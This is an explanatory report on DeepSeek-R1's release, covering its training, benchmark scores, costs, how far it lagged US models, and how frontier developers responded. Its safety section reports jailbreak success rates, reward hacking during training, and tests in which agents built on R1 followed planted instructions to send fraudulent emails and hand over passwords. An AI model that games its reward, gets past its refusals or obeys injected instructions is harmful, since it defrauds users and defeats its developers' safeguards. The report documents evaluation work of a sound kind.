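# The DeepSeek-R1 release of January 2025 and how frontier AI developers' approach to risk changed after it

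## What happened in January 2025, and what would count as a change in risk posture?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. It is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write text of its own. On mathematics, programming and science questions it came close to the best American models then available, and anyone could download it for free. Many investors and politicians had assumed that American companies held a comfortable lead.

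Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By January 2025 all five had promised governments that they would limit the risk they would accept from their own models. They did so when few other developers seemed able to match them. R1 was an early test of whether such limits hold when a rival nearly catches up.

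### The release

DeepSeek is a small company from Hangzhou. Its controlling shareholder is Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to the Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025). The company built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that DeepSeek trained it to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model to the public in September 2024 with o1-preview. On 20 December, the programmer Simon Willison listed others from Google, from the Chinese model family Qwen and from DeepSeek itself, whose early version was called R1-Lite-Preview, so people who followed the field closely had expected R1.

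*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical paper, describes how the company trained the model. The researchers began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. They gave V3's base version questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and had it write 16 answers to each. Fixed rules gave each answer a reward based on correctness and format. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The researchers gave R1-Zero no worked examples of good reasoning. Over thousands of training steps, its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, because answers reached that way earned more reward.

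R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek's researchers therefore added several training stages for R1. They started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, later trained the model on examples that included ordinary writing, and ended with a round of reward-based training meant to make it more helpful and less harmful.

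R1 differed from o1 less in its method than in its terms of release. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, or weights, and the developer cannot recall them. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights private, as Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) explained that week in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning*. News reports often called R1 "open-source", but DeepSeek did not release its training data. DeepSeek (2025) released the model under the MIT License, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use, and described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1".

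In the same announcement, DeepSeek invited people to distil the model. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, and it is common and legitimate when the owner of the model producing the outputs permits it. DeepSeek had itself distilled R1 into six smaller models, which it released alongside the large one. Unauthorised distillation is training on the outputs of a rival's model against its terms of use or access rules. Within a week, *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reported indications that DeepSeek had used outputs from o1.

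### The app and the share prices

Financial markets took a week to react. AI-related shares were still rising on Wednesday 22 January, after President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres in the US. Over the following weekend, attention turned to DeepSeek's phone app. On Monday 27 January the app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). The app had been out since 10 January, ten days before R1, and its standard chatbot ran on V3.

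That Monday the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, fell just under 17%, erasing $593 billion of market value. Carew and colleagues give this as the largest one-day loss of any company in Wall Street history. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a drop of $279 billion in September 2024, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* (2025). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and the Philadelphia index of chipmakers 9.2%. Some of the steepest losses were further down the supply chain, where Vertiv, which equips data centres, fell 29.9% and the power company Vistra 28.3%.

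The pattern of losses shows that investors feared cheaper training could reduce the industry's need for chips and electricity. They sold the companies that would profit from ever larger data centres because DeepSeek had reported training V3 for less than $6 million, a sum that covered only the final training run. Nothing in the sell-off reflected a judgement that R1 was dangerous. Nvidia regained 8.9% on the Tuesday, according to Inquirer's *Nvidia, US stocks close higher after Chinese AI shock*, but was still almost 10% below the previous Friday's close.

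On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen had already called R1 the "Sputnik moment" of AI, a reference to the Soviet satellite that set off the space race in 1957.

"The R1 shock" is shorthand for several events within about a month: the release of a cheap general model in December, the rise of a popular app, the release of a strong reasoning model with open weights, and a record fall in share prices. A research team at a rival company could have begun to respond before Christmas, while a member of Congress probably had no reason to respond until 27 January.

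### Risk posture and safety frameworks

A developer's risk posture is how much risk it accepts in practice. Part of it is written down in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. For example, a framework might require certain protections before the developer sells a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon.

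Most of the frameworks in force after R1 go back to a promise made eight months earlier. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Under the text of the promise (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it is reduced. It must also explain which safeguards will keep its models below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The promise is voluntary, and no regulator enforces it. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese model developer, Zhipu, but not DeepSeek.

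Near-parity with such a rival could push a developer's risk posture in either direction. Tests and safeguards take time and money, which is a greater disadvantage when a competitor does without them. Withholding a capability also prevents less harm once a downloadable model offers something similar. Developers discuss this as marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. But a company that believes a rival is copying its outputs, or might steal its weights, has a reason to guard both more closely. A single developer could loosen its release rules while tightening its security, so an overall verdict of "looser" or "tighter" may obscure what changed.

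### Five channels and three tests

Changes in a developer's risk posture show up in five areas. The first is what its executives say in interviews, essays and testimony. The second is how quickly it releases models, including how long it tests each one and whether it publishes a system card (a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards) at release. The third is how it revises its safety framework. The fourth is how it lobbies governments, for instance over export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China and other countries. The fifth is how it protects its model weights and controls who uses its models. Statements are the easiest of these to change, and security is the hardest to observe from outside because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences.

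In each channel, three questions separate a response to R1 from a coincidence or a change of tone.

A change meets the timing test if it came after 20 January 2025. A change that a company had announced or scheduled before then does not count as a response to R1, even if it took effect later.

The citation test is whether the document, or the speaker's own explanation, mentions R1 or DeepSeek. The result is useful evidence, but it can mislead. Someone may cite a foreign rival to justify what they already wanted to do, and a company that cut its testing under competitive pressure would be reluctant to admit it. A missing mention is most informative in the frameworks, because the Seoul signatories committed to publicly explaining any change in their approach.

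A change is substantive if it alters a duty, a threshold or a date, and not only the reasons given. A framework drops a duty if it once required outside testing before release and now only recommends it. It raises a threshold if safeguards now begin at a higher level of capability. A company changes a date if it brings a launch forward by two months. Adding a paragraph about competition with China while leaving the requirements as they were changes only the reasons, though it may prepare for a substantive change later.

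A policy change can be substantive, and its defenders can cite R1, without R1 having caused it. On 27 January David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that DeepSeek's model showed how competitive the AI race would be, and that Trump had been right to rescind President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, according to NBC DFW. The rescission was a substantive change, but Trump had signed it a week earlier, on the day of R1's release, and had signalled it for months, so R1 was a justification found afterwards.

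The other case is o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January, after R1 but on a schedule set before it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in December that he expected the model by the end of January, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3 mini*. The release date is therefore not evidence that R1 sped up o3-mini, even though Altman had just responded to DeepSeek by saying that he would fast-track product releases, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman vows ‘better models’ as China’s DeepSeek disrupts global AI* reported.

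### What else happened in the same weeks

R1 arrived in a crowded season. Five other events could each explain some of the changes that followed.

- **20 December 2024: OpenAI previews o3.** On the last day of a series of product announcements, OpenAI showed its next reasoning model and called for safety researchers to test it. Its chart gave o3 a score of 96.7% on a mathematics competition on which o1 had scored 83.3%. The race in reasoning models was thus already fast, and a quicker sequence of releases in 2025 could follow from it without any help from DeepSeek. The preview also included a new method of safety training and, under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), access for outside safety researchers to unreleased models, so some safety measures of early 2025 predate R1 as well.

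- **20 January 2025: the US administration changes.** Trump took office on the day of R1's release and revoked Biden's order on AI, number 14110, along with dozens of others. The list is in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Lawyers had expected the move: an alert published two days later, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), described it as "previewed for several months". A company that wanted good relations with the new government had reason to talk less about risk from that day on.

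- **23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179.** Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His order, published as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told officials to find and undo actions under Biden's order that stood in the way, and to deliver an action plan within 180 days. DeepSeek appears nowhere in the text, which Trump signed four days before the market fell. The plan gave every developer something to lobby about until late July.

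- **February 2025: the Seoul deadline.** The signatories had promised their frameworks in time for the next summit, in France. Work on them was under way well before R1. The UK government had called developers to San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024 to set out the details. A cluster of new or revised frameworks in early February is what the promise of May 2024 would lead one to expect.

- **10 and 11 February 2025: the Paris summit.** The French hosts replaced the earlier summits' focus on safety with one on innovation and investment, as CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes. Vice President JD Vance warned there against "excessive regulation", in a speech that DW covered, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the final declaration. The change of theme did not begin with R1, however. British officials were already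 calling the event the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024.

### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing what developers did before and after 20 January would not isolate R1's effect, because the events above would have changed some of their behaviour even without R1. Four of the five fall within 22 days of the release, and most of them would push in the same direction, towards faster releases and less public talk of risk.

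Researchers usually handle this problem by finding a comparison group of similar companies that the event did not affect. There is none here, because every frontier developer learned of R1 at about the same time and nearly all of them answered to the same new government. The closest substitute is to compare companies that R1 affected in different ways. Meta had built its position on giving away the weights of its Llama models, so DeepSeek competed with it directly. Anthropic sold access to models whose weights it kept private. If R1 was the main cause, their responses should differ accordingly, whereas a change in Washington's attitude should have affected both in much the same way. This comparison can support a conclusion but is unlikely to settle it, because there are so few companies and each has its own plans and habits.

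R1's effects are also hard to separate from those of US policy. Trump and Sacks used DeepSeek to argue for policies they already favoured, which may have made those policies easier to carry through. When a developer then adjusted to the policies, R1 had some part in the result, though no one could say how much.

The best available guide to what developers would have done without R1 is what they had put on record before 20 January, including release dates they had announced, drafts they had discussed and positions they had taken with governments. A later change is good evidence of an effect if it departs from that record and the developer names DeepSeek as the reason. R1 explains very little when a company did in March what it had said in November it would do.

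## How close to the American frontier was R1, and how dangerous was it?

R1 gave developers a reason to rethink their approach to risk only if it came close to their own models or could do serious harm. It matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but was roughly half a year behind American models on tasks that matter more for national security. Its safeguards were weak, but when it was released it was probably not capable enough for this to create a serious new danger.

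### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and turning it into R1 took about 5% as much chip time as that training.

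R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1, learned by comparing 16 of its own answers to each question. For example, if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards whatever the four correct answers have in common. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero, so the model learns only from questions that it can solve some of the time.

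Two limits kept the model from changing too fast. One capped the credit it could gain from making an answer more or less likely in a single update, and the other penalised it for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek's researchers did not use a second neural network as the grader, because models learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

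*DeepSeek-R1* describes four further stages that led to the model DeepSeek released:

1. **Readable examples.** Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base version on a few thousand of these, meaning that it trained the model to imitate them.
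2. **Reinforcement learning on checkable questions.** This repeated R1-Zero's training, with an added reward for staying in one language. The extra reward made the reasoning easier to read and cost a little performance.
3. **A larger set of examples.** The model from the second stage wrote several answers to each of many questions, and the researchers kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and factual answers, and fine-tuned V3's base version on the whole set.
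4. **Reinforcement learning for general use.** The last round mixed checkable questions with two learned graders, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness grader on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used the learned graders only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports the model's scores after each stage of training. Training on the readable examples lowered its score on AIME, a mathematics test, from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0%, and the later stages raised it to 79.8%. Over the same stages, its score on a test of general helpfulness rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. R1-Zero thus already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, and most of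 the later work went into making a usable assistant.

DeepSeek made the six smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples. It did no reinforcement learning on them. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. A weaker model can therefore acquire much of a strong reasoning model's ability by training on its outputs, with far less compute than reinforcement learning would take, which helps explain why a lead in this kind of model is hard to keep.

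### R1's scores beside o1's

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, about five weeks older than R1.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 49.2% | 48.9% |
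| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek's phrase "on par" fits the results in mathematics and most of the programming, but not those in factual knowledge, where R1 was 17 points behind. Small differences in the table mean little. R1's lead on the 2024 AIME, for example, was less than a fifth of one problem out of 30. DeepSeek also took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because its researchers had difficulty using o1 from mainland China. OpenAI's chart of December 2024 had given o1 83.3% on the 2024 AIME.

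R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while o1 solved 12.0. The competition took place after R1's release, so the answers could not have been in its training data and its score reflected real mathematical ability. Ordinary users also rated R1 highly. On 24 January 2025, after adjustment for differences in style, it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

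These comparisons include only models the public could use. OpenAI had already previewed the stronger o3, so its staff would have seen a larger lead than outsiders did.

### What the cost figures include

The figure of less than $6 million that unsettled investors is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips used to train V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries, the cost of acquiring data, and the price of buying a cluster of 2,048 chips instead of renting it.

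*DeepSeek-R1* gives a still smaller figure for R1 itself, 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at the same hourly price: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1. This excludes V3, the model R1 was built on, and earlier trial runs on a smaller model. Adding V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still covers only the successful runs.

Within those limits, the figures are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas for training computation and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours for V3, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper chip time. V3 was an efficient design that followed the known relationship between computation and results.

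The missing costs can be significant, however. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a fully open American model, cites V3's $5.576 million as an example of the single-figure reporting its team chose to avoid. The team instead reported elapsed time, which was about 56 days on 1,024 chips for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The initial training of the base model used most of the chip time, but the later stages also used some that the usual single figure omits. For example, comparing four settings for one fine-tuning stage took about 37,000 chip hours. The 56 days still exclude substantial research into new ideas.

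It was therefore a mistake to compare $6 million with an American company's whole research budget, as many people did. But a company that already had the staff, chips and experience could produce a model like R1 for an additional few million dollars, so others could soon follow.

DeepSeek's advantage was less clear in the cost of using its models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the AI Safety Institute until mid-2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at the time, V3.1, for 35% less on average. By May 2026, however, DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests (CAISI, 2026).

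### How many months behind was it?

Researchers usually express the gap between two countries' or companies' models as a lag, the number of months since the leader first reached the follower's current level. The lag depends heavily on which tests they use to measure that level.

In June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, told a House committee that R1 had been about six months behind the US frontier when it came out, and was comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024 (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). In September, he wrote to Congress that R1 had "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to 6 (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

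The six-month figure in that claim rests on tests of computer security, AI research and biology that Anthropic also runs on its own models, but Clark gave no method for the 18-month figure. The word "temporarily" is also doubtful, because Clark put the lag of R1-0528, an update DeepSeek released in May 2025, at about six months as well. Clark also had an interest in the result, since he asked Congress for stricter export controls in the same answers.

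Some of Anthropic's results suggest a gap of more than six months. In one test, models had to speed up the training of another AI model. R1's median improvement was 0.4% and R1-0528's was 8.5%, while the Claude model from October 2024 had reached 26.25%. R1-0528 was therefore more than seven months behind on that task.

Outside estimates support the claim that R1 cut the lag, but not the claim that the lag had been 18 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, places V3 9.8 months behind the leading closed models (those whose weights are kept private) in December 2024, the widest gap it records. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. Comparing open-weight with closed models, as both do, is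 only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States, but DeepSeek was the leading developer of open-weight models at the time.

Several other sources give later estimates. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, does the same for computer security alone. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range in a report available in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

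| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 2 to 3.5 |
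| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | The same, on public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | The same, on private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight and US models | 4 |
| Huxiu, on the think tank | 2026 | Chinese and US models | 3 to 12 |
| Barry | November 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, computer security | 6 to 7 |

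Much of the disagreement comes from the choice between public and private tests. Developers can tune a model towards a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, and neither is easy with a test they have never seen. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with American models two months older on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI put the lag at eight months, using tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished.

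CAISI's method comes from school exam statistics, where it separates students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half where ability equals difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about twelve times the odds.

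The gap also varied by field. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but it solved only 32% of a set of difficult computer-security challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. R1 had shown the same pattern in 2025, when it was nearly level in mathematics but clearly behind in security-related work. DeepSeek's models therefore caught up sooner in the capabilities that worried investors than in those that concern safety frameworks.

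CAISI has reasons to find a large gap. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the results to declare that "American AI dominates". But private tests independent of the government point to a similar figure, and CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. The higher estimates are probably more accurate for security-related abilities, and the lower ones for the kinds of task on public leaderboards. On either estimate, open-weight models have stayed within a year of the frontier since R1, so developers have had to assume that such models will remain close behind.

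### What R1 could do

Clark reported in September that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had found that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks". In the tests behind this finding, R1 scored about 17 out of 100 on tasks related to pandemic pathogens and R1-0528 scored about 22, according to Clark. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, scored more than 80.

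Anthropic's finding is more credible because the company would have gained from calling R1 dangerous. It competed with DeepSeek and wanted Congress to restrict DeepSeek's access to chips. Outsiders cannot fully check the judgement, though, because Anthropic did not disclose the tasks or the score at which it would have called a risk materially new.

R1's overall lag of six months behind the American frontier did not apply to every subject, and its knowledge was strong in places. On the hardest questions in one of Anthropic's tests on biological weapons, R1 did better than both human experts and the newest Claude models. In a separate test of virology knowledge, it scored 38.6% against a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu. Neither result shows that R1 could have guided someone through the whole of a dangerous project, and its low score on the wider set of biology tasks suggests that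 it could not.

### What R1 refused to do

A model's safeguards are separate from its abilities. Anthropic tested R1-0528 and two Claude 4 models on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 (17%), while the Claude models refused 13 (54%) and 12 (50%). Anthropic expected a model to refuse at least half, a standard its own models only just met.

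With so few questions, the margin of error is wide. A standard 95% interval puts R1-0528's refusal rate between 7% and 36%, and those of the Claude models between 31% and 72%. If R1-0528 and the Claude model with 12 refusals were equally likely to refuse, a gap this large would turn up by chance in about 3% of such tests. The result is therefore good evidence that R1-0528 refused less often, but the true difference could be anywhere from 7 to 54 percentage points. Specialists chose the questions because they were dangerous, so the rates do not carry over to harmful requests in general. The refusal counts also do not show whether R1-0528's answers were correct.

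Other testers used jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past a model's refusals. At the end of January 2025, researchers from the network equipment company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection, and applied automated jailbreaks. R1 complied with all 50, the worst result in the group, but some widely used American models did little better. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% of the requests and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%.

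DeepSeek's own tests, in the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, are larger and in some ways more damaging. The researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from discrimination to cybercrime, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They also combined questions from this set with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. A version of GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample.

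| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter is a second system around the model. It checks each conversation for risky keywords, sends any that contain them to V3 for review, and withdraws the answer if V3 classifies it as unsafe. It worked well in the test, mostly through refusals. With the filter on, R1 refused 87.3% of the jailbroken questions. But the filter runs on DeepSeek's own service and is not part of the model people download. DeepSeek advises companies that run R1 themselves to build something similar, but cannot make them do so.

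Guo and colleagues call R1's safety without the filter "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. The table supports this for plain questions but contradicts it for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. R1 and V3 were trained from the same base model, so something in R1's training that V3 did not share left R1 far easier to jailbreak than V3.

Some of the R1 answers rated unsafe were not dangerous. Only 35% of its unfiltered responses on HarmBench were safe, but DeepSeek attributes much of this poor result to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. When the testers looked only at the final answers, the share rated safe rose to 58%, so much of the objectionable text was in the chain of thought.

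DeepSeek did at least part of this work after the release. It recorded some results in April 2025, and the comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been released in January. Clark noted in September that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American developers, had published no policy committing it to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

The US government got a similar result with different questions. NIST reported that when CAISI's testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also tried the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as reading email or running software, and planted malicious instructions where the agents would find them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In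 the simulation, some sent fraudulent emails or handed over passwords.

The weakness of R1's safeguards is the best-established fact about its safety, because three organizations with different interests all found that jailbreaks worked on R1 or its update most or all of the time. Cisco sells security products, CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, and DeepSeek had an interest in presenting its model well.

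### From R1 to later models

Weak safeguards do little harm in a model that can give little dangerous help, and Anthropic's evidence suggests this was broadly true of R1. This limits how far R1 supports arguments from marginal risk. R1 strengthened the case that a refusal prevents little harm in mathematics or ordinary programming, but not in the more dangerous kinds of biology and computer security. R1 could not do most of what the newest American models could in those areas, so it was a poor reason to relax the protections on those models.

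The longer-term warning is more serious because it still applies if R1's abilities change. Between January and May 2025, R1's success rate on one of Anthropic's hard security challenges rose from zero to about 40%. Use of DeepSeek's models was also growing quickly, and NIST counted a nearly 1,000% increase in downloads between January and the autumn. Better safety training by DeepSeek would help less than it would in a closed model, since anyone with the weights can train them further, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge could undo the model's protections.

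By late 2026 the abilities had begun to catch up in at least one field, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. In a joint report the following month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the risks were increasing as Chinese models became more capable, and warned that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how those models behave.

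The lag also roughly measures how long a frontier developer's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability out of general reach. If open-weight models are six to eight months behind in computer security, and their protections are as easy to get around as R1's, then a refusal built into a leading American model delays a determined attacker by about that long. Others can use that time to repair software or prepare defences, but the delay ends whether or not they have done so.

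## What did the leading developers say about R1 in the first weeks?

Within about three weeks of R1's release, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all commented on it publicly. Most of them treated it as a commercial challenge. Only Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed whether the model was safe, and he did not think it was dangerous yet. R1 changed what some of them said about the size of the American lead but did little to change the policies they recommended.

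| Speaker and occasion | Date in 2025 | View of R1 | Comment on R1's own safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), posts on X | 27 January | A commercial challenge | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), earnings call | 29 January | A commercial challenge, and a contest over whose standard wins | None |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft), earnings call | 29 January | Part of an existing trend, and good for business | Microsoft offered it with safety checks |
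| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), essay | 29 January | Normal on cost, but it raised the stakes of the race with China | None |
| Sam Altman, answer on Reddit | 31 January | A commercial challenge that would shrink OpenAI's lead | None |
| Dario Amodei, interview | February | The same as in his essay | Worst result in Anthropic's bioweapons tests, but not yet dangerous |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Paris | 9 and 10 February | Nothing new scientifically, but important geopolitically | None |

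### Altman on competition

Altman first responded on Monday 27 January, the day the market fell. He called R1 an "impressive model" and promised that OpenAI would "deliver much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reports that he also found it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before", referring to the computing power used to train and run models. Altman had a strong reason to say this, because investors were betting that day that compute would matter less, and OpenAI had presented its plans for the Stargate data centres less than a week earlier.

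On 31 January, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. He replied that OpenAI would produce better models, "but we will maintain less of a lead than we did ..." (Fortune, 2025). In the same session, he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

Sam Altman's tone stayed friendly in February. He told reporters in Tokyo that OpenAI had no plans to sue DeepSeek and was "happy to have another competitor", according to the South China Morning Post. On a podcast released on 11 February, he said DeepSeek "did some nice work" but played down its contribution to research, according to KrASIA's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman weighs in on DeepSeek, says it did “nice work”*. He did not discuss R1's weak safeguards in any of these remarks, or what a smaller lead would mean for OpenAI's safety work.

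### Amodei's case for export controls

Amodei published the most detailed response, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, on 29 January. He argued that R1's cost should have surprised nobody and that DeepSeek's releases made limits on chip sales to China "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

His argument about cost starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs only $5 million. But companies still spend the same amount or more to get a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much more to them. Cheaper training therefore does not reduce the demand for chips.

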